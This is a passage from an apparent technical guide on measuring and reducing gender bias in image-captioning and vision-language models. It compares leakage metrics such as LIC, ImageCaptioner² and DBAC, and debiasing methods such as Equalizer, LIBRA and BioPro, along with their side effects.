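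The researchers then made small changes to the pictures, such as blurring the background or masking a tenth of the objects, and checked that people still perceived the same gender. They asked six vision-language models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and measured bias as the gap between the shares of men and women who got a "yes". Slightly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision's gap by 166% on COCO. Across all the tests, the largest change in the gap was 175% for models that write text and 43% for versions of CLIP. Changes in lighting mostly moved the gap by less than 10%.

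These percentages can exaggerate the effect because they are relative to the original gap. If the gap was 2 percentage points, a change of 166% would move it to about 5 points or to about −1, reversing its direction. Hirota and colleagues left out cases where the original gap was close to zero, but small gaps can still produce large percentages. The questions also concern character and jobs, so captions might be less sensitive.

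Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks often measure models' responses to the setting instead of gender bias. That is true if the aim is to isolate the effect of the person's appearance. But captioning systems have to describe women in the settings where they are photographed, and a system that calls a woman a man because she is holding a snowboard still gets the caption wrong. An audit therefore needs ordinary photographs to measure how often such errors happen and paired tests to help explain why.

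Balancing every object, colour and background between images of women and images of men is impractical, so Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how much a bias score changes when the setting changes. For the invented system at the start of this section, the auditor would recalculate the 12% and 3% after blurring the backgrounds and again after masking some objects, then publish all the results.

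*Hide and Seek* (October 2026) measures how the objects in a picture affect the gendered words in its caption. It finds the parts of the picture that show an object, hides them, and measures how the probabilities of masculine and feminine words change. If hiding a tie makes masculine words less likely, the tie was pushing the caption towards them. The study tested 79 types of object on ten captioning models, from older systems to GPT-4o, and listed the 20 objects that pushed each model's captions most strongly in each direction. Ties were on the masculine list for nine of the ten models, toasters for eight, and backpacks and sandwiches for seven. Cakes were on the feminine list for seven models, and hair dryers, teddy bears, carrots and umbrellas for six.

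If the ten lists were random, one or two of the 79 objects would still appear on six or more of them, so the results for ties and toasters are much firmer than those for carrots. Sighted people also use ties to judge gender, and hiding a tie may cover part of the person's body, so stereotypes don't fully explain its effect. The toaster's effect is harder to explain without stereotypes.

The method ignores captions with no gender words, so it can't show whether an object makes a model more likely to name a gender at all. For example, detecting that a model usually writes "person" but switches to "woman" when the image contains a cake would require counts of the captions without gender words.

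## Measuring whether the model adds bias to its data

A gap between groups in a model's captions may come from the reference captions. If the people who wrote those captions mention kitchens mostly when they describe women, a model that imitates them perfectly will do the same. Bias amplification is the amount by which a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Auditors measure amplification separately because cleaner data may remove a skew the model copied, but not one it adds.

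### Counting who appears with what

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured amplification for models that label the activities and objects in a picture. For each activity, they calculated the share of its pictures that show each gender:

share of women in cooking = cooking pictures with women / (cooking pictures with women + cooking pictures with men)

In the training data, women did the cooking in 67% of the cooking pictures. The trained model put a woman in that role in 84% of its cooking predictions. The amplification is therefore 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17, and the gap between women and men doubled from 34 to 68 percentage points.

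The full measure repeats this subtraction for every activity, using only the gender that has more than half of that activity's training pictures, and averages the results. A positive average means the model exaggerates the skews in its data.

The cut-off of one half is misleading when a dataset is unbalanced. The COCO pictures with gender labels show 2.25 times as many men as women, so an object unrelated to gender will appear with a man 69% of the time, and the measure will count it as biased towards men. A later version by Wang and Russakovsky corrects for this.

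### Why word counts fail for captions

A labelling model chooses from a fixed list, so its answers are easy to count, but a captioning model can describe the same thing in many ways. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, point out that a word count treats "cooking" and "making dinner" as different activities. It also treats "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking" as the same.

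In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) tested how much word counts miss. For each of three objects (a bed, a frisbee and an umbrella), they selected 50 human captions about men and 50 about women from COCO. This balanced gender and object, but not the verbs. For the bed, 30 of the men's captions used a form of "lay" and 20 a form of "sit", and the women's captions had the opposite split. In later rounds, they increased the imbalance to 45 against 5.

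Two measures based on gender and object labels gave 0.5, meaning no bias, in every round. A classifier given the whole caption scored between 0.64 and 0.89, with higher scores when the imbalance was greater. Counting "lay" and "sit" would also have revealed the bias, but only if the auditor had known to look for those verbs.

### Guessing gender from the remaining words

A classifier can look for clues to a person's gender without a word list. Wang, Zhao and colleagues introduced this test for labelling models in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). It measures leakage, their term for how well someone can guess a protected attribute from text or features that do not name it. They trained one classifier to guess a person's gender from the human labels for a picture, and another to guess it from the model's labels.

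A model that makes random errors can leak less than its training data because the errors obscure clues in the labels it produces. The researchers therefore compared the model with human labels containing the same amount of random error. They call their figures a lower bound, since a better classifier might find clues that theirs missed.

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia adapted the test to captions and called it LIC, for Leakage for Image Captioning. It works as follows:

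1. Collect pictures with perceived gender labels, in equal numbers for women and men. The paper used 5,966 COCO pictures to train the classifiers and 662 to test them.
2. Replace every gender word in the human and model captions with the same placeholder.
3. In the human captions, also replace every word that the model never uses. People have a larger vocabulary, and their extra words would give the classifier extra clues, which would hide some of the amplification.
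4. Train one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the model's captions.
5. For each test caption, record the classifier's confidence if its guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Average these values and multiply by 100.
6. Subtract the human score from the model's score.

If the captions contained no clues to gender, the classifier would be right half the time with 50% confidence, and the score would be 25. In this invented example with four pictures, "someone" stands for the placeholder, and the numbers are the classifier's confidence in the correct gender.

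| Person | Human caption | Confidence | Model caption | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Someone slicing bread at a counter | 0.6 | Someone cooking in a kitchen | 0.7 |
| Woman | Someone riding a skateboard | 0.3 | Someone doing a trick on a skateboard | 0.2 |
| Man | Someone in a suit | 0.8 | Someone in a suit and tie | 0.9 |
| Man | Someone throwing a frisbee in a park | 0.6 | Someone playing frisbee | 0.7 |

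Both classifiers classify the woman on the skateboard as a man, so her captions score 0. The human captions score (0.6 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.50, or 50. The model's captions score (0.7 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.575, or 57.5. The LIC is the difference, 7.5, so gender is easier to predict from the model's captions than from the human ones, even though neither set contains a gender word.

In the real test, all nine captioning models had a positive LIC, between 3.7 and 11.8. The human captions scored about 38 to 40, well above 25, so more than half of the leakage in most models' captions was already present in what people wrote.

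A low LIC doesn't mean that a model is good. NIC, the 2015 Show and Tell model, had the lowest score, but it also had the least accurate captions and got gender wrong 14.3% of the time. Leakage isn't always a fault. A caption that correctly mentions a dress helps the classifier guess "woman", which raises the score just as a stereotype would. Subtracting the human score allows for some of these accurate clues, but a model that correctly mentioned more dresses than people did would get a worse score.

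LIC can also measure bias related to skin tone. All nine models again scored above zero, between 4.5 and 8.6, but the test set had only 220 pictures.

#### Hiding the person

Hirota and colleagues also hid parts of the pictures to find out where the clues came from. They tested an older model, SAT, and a newer one, Oscar.

| What the model could see | SAT's leakage score | Oscar's leakage score |
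|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| The most gendered object hidden | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| The person hidden | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Both hidden | 37.2 | 39.0 |

The paper concludes that the language part of each model produces much of the bias, since the scores stayed well above 25 with both the person and the object hidden. That may go too far, because the rest of the scene was still visible, and a setting such as a football pitch is also a clue. With both hidden, the captions leaked about as much as human captions of the full pictures, which suggests that most of the *added* leakage came from how the models described the person.

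### A model that made fewer gender errors but leaked more

The paper's most surprising result concerns Equalizer, a training method that pushes a model to choose gender words based on the part of the picture that shows the person. The fair comparison is with NIC+, the same model trained without Equalizer.

| Model | Gender errors | LIC with LSTM | LIC with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3% | 3.7 | −0.8 |
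| NIC+ | 12.9% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7% | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Transformer | 3.6% | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| Oscar | 1.4% | 9.2 | 4.9 |

LSTM and BERT are text encoders, which turn a caption into numbers that the classifier takes as input. The researchers trained the LSTM from scratch, while BERT was already trained on a large body of text.

Equalizer cut gender errors by about two fifths, but it had the highest LIC of all nine models with either encoder. Hirota and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to get gender right also adds other words it associates with that gender, including words for things that aren't in the picture. For example, a model that is surer it sees a woman might be more likely to mention a handbag. The direct evidence for this explanation is thin, since a separate measure of how strongly gender affects which objects the captions mention rose only from 0.17 to 0.20.

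The evidence that leakage increased is much stronger. The researchers found the increase with the LSTM and with both versions of BERT they tried, and it was several times larger than the variation between training runs. An auditor who checked only the gender words would have reported that Equalizer reduced bias and missed the change in the rest of the caption.

### Adding the picture to the test

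Bakr, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *ImageCaptioner2*, object that LIC evaluates captions without using the images and that its results can depend on the text encoder. With an LSTM encoder, LIC shows NIC amplifying bias (3.7), but with BERT it shows NIC slightly reducing it (−0.8). The choice of encoder also changes whether Transformer scores better or worse than another model, UpDn.

The measure ImageCaptioner² makes three changes to LIC. It gives the classifier the picture, with the person hidden, as well as the caption. It replaces the text classifier with a captioning model, which reads the caption and completes the sentence "Therefore, the gender is". It also counts the model's confidence in the correct gender even when the model guesses wrong. LIC counts that confidence only when the guess is right, so a caption scores 0 if the confidence is 0.49 and 0.51 if it is 0.51, although neither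 caption reveals much. With the new scoring rule, the four pictures in the invented example would give 57.5 for the human captions and 62.5 for the model's, an amplification of 5 instead of 7.5.

Bakr and colleagues tested ImageCaptioner² with two different captioning models as judges. Results from both showed that all nine models amplify gender bias, whereas LIC's two encoders gave conflicting results for one of the nine. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 97%, compared with 92% for LIC's encoders, so ImageCaptioner² was slightly more consistent.

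To find out which measure matches human opinion, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of people whose gender and race nobody could make out. The nine models captioned the pictures, and people tried to guess each pictured person's gender from the captions. The models' scores on this test had a correlation of 0.80 with ImageCaptioner² and 0.54 with LIC. With only nine models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 0.3 to 0.96 for ImageCaptioner² and −0.2 to 0.9 for LIC, so the test can't establish which measure is better.

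ImageCaptioner² also gives Equalizer a worse score than NIC+, 5.93 against 3.18 with one judge and 3.08 against 1.16 with the other. On the pictures of unidentifiable people, however, Equalizer did better, scoring 61.5 against 87.5 for how guessable the person's gender was from the captions. Both results can be right, because Equalizer seems to guess less when the person's gender is unclear and to add more gendered detail when it is clear. An audit should therefore test clear and unclear pictures separately.

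### Which way the bias runs

LIC gives one number for a whole set of captions, so it can't identify what triggered the bias. Suppose a model writes "a woman is holding a knife" too often. It may be wrongly predicting the person's gender from the knife, or wrongly predicting the knife from the person's gender. Nair and colleagues note that these faults need different training pictures. Pictures of men with knives would help with the first, and pictures of women with other objects would help with the second.

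Their measure, DBAC, gives a score for each direction. For the effect of gender on objects, it hides the gender words and has a classifier guess the gender, much as LIC does. It then multiplies the classifier's performance by the frequency of the object and divides by the frequency of the gender, which turns the result into an estimate of how likely the object is given the gender. For the effect of objects on gender, it hides the object words and has the classifier guess the object. The final score in each direction is:

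score = 100 × (model's bias − human captions' bias) / (model's bias + human captions' bias)

A score of 0 means that the model's captions are as biased as the human ones. NIC scores 27 for the effect of objects on gender, which means that its bias is about 1.75 times that of the human captions.

DBAC and LIC also differ in how they handle words in the human captions that the model never uses. LIC replaces them all with the same placeholder, so "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" can become identical, which makes the human captions look less biased than they are. DBAC replaces each one with the closest word in the model's vocabulary, such as "chair" for "seat". When Nair and colleagues made the same change to LIC, its score for the human captions rose by about 4 to 6% on average, so the original LIC probably overstates amplification a little.

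To test the directional score, the researchers gradually hid the people in COCO pictures and had a captioning model, BLIP, describe the pictures. BLIP had to rely increasingly on the objects around the person. DBAC's score for the effect of objects on gender rose at every step, from 10 to 33. LIC fell from 11.3 to 9.0, rose to 10.8, then fell to 0.1.

#### What the scores for 13 models mean

Nair and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested scored below zero for the effect of gender on objects, and eight scored above zero for the effect of objects on gender. They conclude that builders should concentrate on how models infer gender from objects. Equalizer's results were again mixed. It did slightly better than NIC on inferring gender from objects, scoring 25.5 to NIC's 27.4, but much worse on inferring objects from gender, scoring −8.9 to NIC's −43.7. The second result fits the explanation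 that Equalizer adds gendered detail.

I would be cautious about the other conclusions. LIC found that every model it tested amplifies gender bias, but DBAC, with nearly the same classifier test, found that every model reduces the effect of gender on objects. The difference probably comes from DBAC's extra steps, such as multiplying by how common an object is. That step assumes the object is the only informative word left in the caption. DBAC acknowledges that other words can distort the score, and its own test with "lay" and "sit" shows that such words can carry all of the bias.

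The claim that DBAC works with any text encoder is also too strong. Across six encoders trained from scratch, its gender scores varied 84% less than LIC's on average, relative to their size. This comparison disadvantages LIC because many of its scores were close to zero, where a small change is large in relative terms. But DBAC's scores changed sign for at least six of the 13 models with encoders pretrained on other text. Equalizer's score, for example, was positive with all six encoders trained from scratch and negative with all four pretrained ones. The paper also gives BLIP's score as both 9.98 and −9.98 for the same encoder, and Att2in's score has the same inconsistency in sign.

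An auditor should therefore run a leakage test with several encoders, including some of each kind, and report the direction of bias only if the results agree. Differences between two versions of the same model, such as NIC+ with and without Equalizer, seem more reliable than the claim that any one model amplifies bias.

All of these measures also need the training data. Three of the 13 models never trained on COCO's captions, and Nair and colleagues say these models' scores show only a difference from the COCO captions, not amplification. The same is true of most current vision-language models, because they learn from huge collections that auditors can't see. An auditor can measure how much more these models' captions leak than human captions of the same pictures, but can't tell whether the model or its data is responsible.

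### When a caption becomes another model's prompt

A caption can also pass bias on to a model that uses it. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT describe the emotion or activity of a person in a picture in up to 60 words. They gave the description to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, then compared the people in the original and generated pictures. Repeating the process changed little, so they used one round per picture for the main experiment.

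For photographs of happy faces from the dataset RAF-DB, the people changed as follows.

| Perceived group | Original pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 59.1% | 92.0% |
| Aged 40 or over | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Asian | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| Black | 8.2% | 19.7% |

Women's share grew for every emotion in RAF-DB. In a dataset of everyday scenes, their share of pictures of dance and music grew from 23% to 66%. Women also became more common in pictures of sport, contrary to the usual stereotype, so the changes don't simply exaggerate familiar associations.

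Most of the descriptions used neutral words such as "person" and rarely mentioned age or ethnicity. The captions would therefore have passed an audit for gender words, but the image generator had to supply the gender. Neutral captions can work for human readers, who can accept not knowing a person's gender. But a developer who uses them to generate pictures, or to train an image generator, should check the people in the pictures as well as the words in the captions.

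The study can't separate the generator's tendencies from the effect of clues in the descriptions. It would help to compare pictures made from full descriptions with pictures made from a bare prompt such as "a happy person", but the researchers tried such prompts only on a small scale. Some of the change may also come from LLaVA-NeXT's labelling of the people in the generated pictures. The generated faces were often unconvincing. The model recognised happiness in 83 to 85% of the original photographs but in only 47 to 53% of the generated ones.

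### Leakage from a list of attributes

An attribute-based pipeline can run the leakage test without any captions, by trying to guess a protected attribute from the rest of the list. In CelebA, one attribute is enough, and the strong negative correlation that Park and He found between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male" (−0.789) can show how much it reveals. Counts in Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), *SwordBench*, a benchmark for removing concepts from image models, imply that 41.7% of CelebA's pictures have the "Male" label and 47.2% have the lipstick label. These three numbers determine how often the labels occur together:

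correlation = (share with both − 0.417 × 0.472) / √(0.417 × 0.583 × 0.472 × 0.528)

The product in the numerator is 0.197 and the square root is 0.246. Multiplying −0.789 by 0.246 gives −0.194, so the share of pictures with both labels is 0.197 − 0.194 = 0.003. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| Per 1,000 pictures | Lipstick label | No lipstick label |
|---|---|---|
| "Male" label | 3 | 414 |
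| No "Male" label | 470 | 113 |

Suppose a developer deletes "Male" from the list, and someone guesses "woman" when the lipstick label is present and "man" when it isn't. The guess matches the deleted label for 470 + 414 = 884 of every 1,000 pictures, or 88%. Always guessing "woman" would match it for only 58%. By the table's figures, more than 99% of the people with the lipstick label are women, which is consistent with the 99% given in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*.

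The 116 wrong guesses are almost all women without the lipstick label. By comparison, the two labellers in Wu and colleagues' study disagreed about lipstick on 133 of 1,000 faces. So the lipstick label predicts CelebA's gender label about as well as one person's lipstick label predicts another's. Some labellers may have marked lipstick because the face looked female.

Deleting "Wearing Lipstick" as well would not solve the problem, because other attributes also reveal gender, and removing them all would leave almost nothing to describe people with. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* reports that women make up about 96% of people labelled with earrings, 94% of those with blond hair and 92% of those with arched eyebrows. Nearly everyone labelled with heavy makeup is a woman, and nearly everyone labelled with a goatee, moustache or sideburns is a man.

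How much this matters depends on how the pipeline uses the list. In a caption for a blind reader, lipstick is a visible detail the reader may want, and the sample specification allows it. The auditor should check that the pipeline mentions lipstick as often for men who wear it as for women who do. In a score, such as a rating of profile photographs, the same label lets the formula treat women and men differently even though gender isn't an input. A developer who says that such a score ignores gender because "Male" isn't on the list should have to report how well the remaining attributes predict gender.

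### The missing comparison

The most direct test of the objectivity claim would apply the same bias measure to an attribute-based pipeline and an end-to-end model, which goes from picture to caption without a list of attributes. A search found no such study of captioning, though one may exist. The comparison of FuseCap with ShareGPT4V comes close, but FuseCap combines several models' outputs and has no fixed list of attributes.

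The nearest match is a study of activity recognition. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) compared a concept bottleneck model with a neural network that went directly from the picture to the activity. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture on a list of named concepts, then chooses the activity from a weighted sum of those scores. The language model GPT-3 suggested up to 1,976 concepts for the list, mostly objects and places such as "piano" and "beach". Both models used CLIP's image encoder. The study used 20,792 pictures of people doing the 200 activities with the most pictures in the imSitu dataset. It measured amplification with the leakage test from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, including its allowance for errors.

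| System | Correct activity | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a list | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| CLIP without extra training | 30.7% | 7.1% |

The list reduced amplification by about half a percentage point and accuracy by about two and a half points. Tong and colleagues attribute the small reduction in amplification to leakage through the concept scores. Hundreds of small scores that mean little individually can together carry information about the person's gender. For a picture of someone frying food, the concepts with the most weight were sensible, such as a stove and a kitchen. But 332 concepts contributed to the answer, and when the researchers kept only the 25 largest contributions, the model chose "cooking" instead of "frying".

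The researchers then tried deleting the concepts most closely linked to gender. Some were obvious, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but others were "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". Retraining the model without these concepts did not reduce its bias, apparently because it learned to use other concepts in their place. Setting the same concepts to zero without retraining did reduce bias, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

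These results may not carry over fully to captions. A pipeline that keeps only yes-or-no labels scoring above a threshold discards the low scores, which should reduce this kind of leakage. But labels such as lipstick still reveal gender by themselves.

Researchers could compare the two systems by having both caption the same pictures of people, with human captions as a reference. LIC would need a change because it removes from the human captions every word that the model never uses. A pipeline with 40 attributes uses so few words that the human captions would become nearly empty, which would lower their leakage score and make the pipeline seem to amplify bias greatly. Researchers should compare the two systems' own leakage scores, for captions of about the same length, and report gender errors and unsupported opinions beside them. Otherwise, a pipeline that correctly mentions beards and lipstick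 could look more biased than a model that calls every woman "elegant" and every man "confident".

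## Reducing bias and checking what it costs

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing how a captioning model is trained, how it runs or how it is prompted, or by rewriting its captions. In an attribute-based pipeline, they can also edit the list of attributes. A remedy usually improves the measure its developers targeted but often worsens another, so an auditor needs to know both effects.

### Training a model to rely on the person

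*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced Equalizer, a method designed to stop a captioning model from guessing gender from the scene. Equalizer, which later got the worst LIC score, adds two penalties to the training of the Show and Tell model.

The Appearance Confusion Loss uses copies of the pictures in which a patch of average colour covers the person. "Woman" and "man" should then be equally likely, so the penalty is the difference between their probabilities. The Confident Loss uses the uncovered pictures. For a picture of a woman, the penalty is the probability of "man" divided by the probability of "woman". If the model gives "man" 0.2, "woman" 0.5 and "person" 0.3, the penalty is 0.4. The ratio leaves out "person", so the model can still use that word when the person's gender is unclear.

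The table shows how the model's captions described women and men in COCO pictures.

| Pictures of | Training | Right gender | Wrong gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Without Equalizer | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| Women | With Equalizer | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| Men | Without Equalizer | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Men | With Equalizer | 59% | 5% | 36% |

On a test set with equal numbers of women and men, the error rate fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. The difference between the ratio of women to men in the model's captions and the ratio in the human captions fell from 0.51 to 0.13. Showing the model pictures of women more often during training barely helped, and it still got 34% of the women wrong.

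Equalizer made the model more cautious, so it named men correctly much less often. Under the sample specification that is no loss, but METEOR, which compares captions with human-written ones, fell from 25.2 to 24.3. Results also got worse for some objects, which the average doesn't show. For pictures with umbrellas, the gap between the ratio of women to men in the model's captions and in human-written captions more than doubled. For baseball pictures, the error rate rose from 7.2% to 11.3%. When the researchers covered the people in the test pictures, the model still wrote about men twice as often as about women.

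Equalizer also needs an outline of every person in the training pictures, which many datasets lack. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using the model's own attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the picture when it chooses a word. The method, guided attention, erases the region that received the most attention for the gender word in the model's caption. The model must then caption the damaged picture using a gender-neutral word. It is penalised if the erased region showed a laptop, because it can no longer describe the laptop, but it can still write the rest of the caption if the region showed the person.

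To test the method, Tang and colleagues built new splits of COCO, called COCO-GB. COCO's usual test pictures have the same skews as its training pictures, so a model that guesses "man" from a surfboard looks accurate. The test set of the first split, V1, has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, chosen so that each object appears about equally often with both. Eleven versions of existing models got gender wrong 7.7% of the time on the usual test pictures and 12.1% on V1's. The second split, V2, tests models on combinations that are rare in training, such as women with skateboards.

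Guided attention reduced the share of women whom the model called men from 25.1% to 16.9%, and adding outlines for a tenth of the training pictures reduced it to 13.1%. The captions' CIDEr score fell only from 95.1 to 93.7, or to 94.6 with the outlines. But the share of the gender word's attention that fell on the person rose only from about 23% to 26%, or to 30% with the outlines, so it isn't clear that the model makes fewer errors because it relies more on the person.

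Developers often finish training a captioning model by optimizing its CIDEr score directly. Tang and colleagues found that in three of the four models they trained this way, CIDEr rose, but the error rate for women also rose, by an average of five percentage points.

### Repairing captions after a model writes them

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, left the captioning model unchanged and trained a second model, LIBRA, to correct its captions. To create training data, they made human captions biased in two ways. They swapped the gender word when the rest of the caption suggested the opposite gender, so that a woman in a tie became a man in a tie. They also had a language model fill in randomly hidden words, and kept the versions that made gender easier to guess. LIBRA learned to recover the original caption from the biased caption and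 the picture. When applied to a captioning system, it hides a fifth of the words in each caption and rewrites the caption from the picture.

The next table compares LIBRA with Equalizer on the same captioning model. The LIC scores are close to those from the BERT encoder in the previous section.

| System | Wrong gender | LIC | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC+ | 14.6% | 1.4 | 17.5 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.8% | 6.8 | 16.8 |
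| NIC+ with LIBRA | 5.1% | 0.4 | 18.9 |

LIBRA lowered LIC for all nine other models it was tested on, but it raised the gender error rate of the two most accurate, from 3.0% to 4.6% for OSCAR and from 3.5% to 4.1% for GRIT. Hirota and colleagues suggest that OSCAR guesses gender from objects such as skateboards, and that these guesses are usually right on COCO. LIBRA also lowered CIDEr for most of the stronger models, though some of that drop doesn't reflect worse captions. In one example, LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing" for a man beside an ice cream truck, and BLEU-4 fell from 79.6 to 47.5. COCO's caption writers use "posing" mostly for women, so a reference-based metric gives a lower score to a caption that uses it for a man.

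### Changing a vision-language model without retraining it

Researchers designed Equalizer, guided attention and LIBRA for captioning models trained on COCO. Vision-language models have since replaced those systems, and few users can retrain one from scratch. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) lists the usual alternatives: fine-tuning the whole language model, training a small add-on to it, learning a short prefix for the prompt, removing parameters that affect bias but have little effect on general performance, and adding instructions to the prompt. Newer methods change the model's internal calculations as it runs.

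*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* tested how six current open models caption COCO pictures of one person whose gender label was clear. It counted neutral captions as correct, and the error rates for women and men differed by less than two percentage points in every model. The remaining problem is mostly that models guess a person's gender when the picture doesn't make it clear, and the guess then affects other words in the caption.

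*BioPro* addresses the guessing. It uses 5,000 pairs of generated pictures that differ mainly in the person's gender, and subtracts the model's internal representation of one picture in each pair from that of the other. The differences show which directions in the representation carry gender. When captioning a new picture, BioPro removes those directions only if the picture's gender signal is weak.

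The evaluation used the 3,410 unclear COCO pictures mentioned earlier and 10,780 with a clear gender label. Half of each group was reserved for choosing settings. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contain a gender word. Both prompts told the model not to assign a gender when the picture was ambiguous.

| Method | Unclear pictures | Clear pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 36.2 | 80.3 |
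| First prompt | 21.8 | 61.8 |
| Second prompt | 16.3 | 54.9 |
| BioPro on every picture | 20.3 | 61.9 |
| BioPro on weak signals only | 23.0 | 68.7 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 |

BioPro is meant to keep gender words rare in captions of unclear pictures without changing how often they appear for clear ones. By that standard it beats both prompts, though it removed gender words from more than a tenth of the clear pictures' captions. On the newer LLaVA-NeXT the gain was small. Gender words fell from 15.9% to 12.3% on unclear pictures, but they also fell from 72.6% to 64.1% on clear ones.

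An auditor who uses the sample specification would rank the methods differently. Under that specification, a gender word without a source is a fault even when the picture looks clear, so the second prompt does best. The measure also only detects whether a caption contains a gender word, so a caption that calls a woman a man counts as a success on a clear picture.

LIBRA made gender guessing much worse, probably because it learned to restore human captions, and COCO's writers usually name a gender. But METEOR rose from 0.317 to 0.339, so a developer who tracked only caption quality would have kept LIBRA.

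#### Remedies that work by silencing or breaking the model

In *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduce gender errors by strengthening the picture's influence on the words as the model runs. Their tests also show how a bias score can mislead. One variant scored 0.9994 out of 1 for lack of gender bias but named a gender in only nine of 5,000 captions. Nine right-or-wrong results can't average 0.9994, so the score must have counted captions that named no gender as successes. The version they chose scored slightly lower, at 0.9908, and named a gender in 96% of captions.

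They also ran rival methods on simple questions such as whether a picture contains a handbag. One rival made LLaVA answer "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. Another made it answer a question about a teddy bear with a string of 1s. Some of these failures may come from applying a method to a model it wasn't designed for, and the researchers were promoting a competing method. ViD had smaller drawbacks. LLaVA's overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of present objects it recognised fell from 82% to 76%.

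### The examples in a prompt

Developers often put a few example pictures and captions in the prompt to show a vision-language model the style they want. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* tested whether the gender of the people in those examples affects the model's output. It gave six models up to eight examples each. The examples showed only men, only women or equal numbers of both, or were chosen at random.

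Examples of one gender generally increased errors about the other. Phi-3.5-vision got the gender wrong for 2.25% of women in COCO pictures after eight examples of men and 0.79% after eight examples of women. The effect was far larger when models had to choose between "his" and "her". Qwen-VL chose wrongly for 85.5% of women after examples of men and 9.7% after examples of women. Qwen3-VL, one of the newer models, showed almost no effect in captions.

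Many systems choose the examples that most resemble the new picture. Here the pool had twice as many men as women, so this method mostly selected men and did no better than choosing at random. Balancing the pool helped only partly, because the most similar pictures can still all show men.

Phi-3.5-vision was least biased when given no examples. Its error rates for women and men then differed by 0.09 percentage points, compared with 1.0 with eight random examples and 0.75 with eight balanced ones. Although the random examples widened this gap, they raised BLEU-4 from 18.9 to 35.9, mainly because the captions became shorter and more like COCO's.

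The study's own remedy replaces the example photographs with pictures generated from the same captions. Among captions that named a gender, this reduced the gap for most models, but always by less than one percentage point. Most models also named a gender less often, which a developer may or may not want, depending on the specification.

### Asking for an objective description

The simplest way to try to reduce bias is to add an instruction to the prompt. Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves (2026), in *How LLMs See People*, asked two vision-language models to describe people in CelebA photographs in detail, "without making subjective judgments or assumptions beyond what is visible". They collected 1,000 descriptions from Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and 300 from Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion). Then they listed the 100 words each model used most and grouped the words that tended to appear together.

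Llama's most frequent words after "hair" were "woman" and "man", and its top 100 also included "elegance", "professional" and "relaxed". Qwen rarely used gender words, and Roxo and colleagues call its approach more objective. Yet its frequent words included "confident" and "relaxed", grouped with "posture" and "upright". Upright posture is visible in an image, but describing someone as confident requires guessing their state of mind.

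The study didn't test a prompt without the instruction, so its results don't show how much the instruction helped, only that opinions still appeared with it. Wording also mattered in the BioPro experiment, where two prompts asked for the same thing but one removed noticeably more gender words than the other. Developers should therefore treat the prompt as part of the system, store its exact text, and test every change to it.

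Instructions work better when they name the words to avoid and supply a replacement. For example, "Describe posture by the position of the back, shoulders and head" leaves less room for interpretation than "Be objective", which doesn't specify whether "confident" is an opinion. A script can also check the output for banned words.

### Repairing an attribute-based pipeline

In a pipeline, a developer can remove a subjective judgement at the stage where it enters. Five fixes follow from the earlier tests, and each has a side effect that the developer should measure.

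A developer might delete labels that fail the agreement test by dropping every label with a kappa below 0.6, which would remove "Attractive", "Chubby", "High Cheekbones" and "Young". The cut-off is also a judgement, and whether "Bald" passes depends on how common baldness is. The developer should also delete "Male", which passes the test but violates the specification.

Deleting labels can also remove people from the dataset. The smiling woman in the threshold example had just enough labels to stay in, so deleting "No Beard", which adds nothing to her caption, would remove her too. The developer should change the filter along with the list.

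Deleting a label before training is better than correcting for it afterwards. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) subtracts the effect of attractiveness from models that score generated pictures, but calls this only a partial remedy. The correction relies on an attractiveness predictor that is itself biased, and the skewed preferences stay in the data. The paper puts more weight on its finding that the wording of instructions changes how much bias ends up in the data.

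**Adding "not visible" as a third value** for hidden features means relabelling some faces and retraining the classifier. The value may also be more common for some groups. A headscarf hides the hair, ears and often the neck, so a rule that requires a minimum number of visible features would discard women who wear one more often. The developer should compare the rate of "not visible" between groups before using it in any filter.

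**An attribute pipeline should store scores instead of yes or no.** If three of five labellers see grey hair, the recorded score should be 0.6. This preserves the disagreement and lets an auditor test other thresholds later. Caption readers have little use for the number, so the caption can mention only features with high scores.

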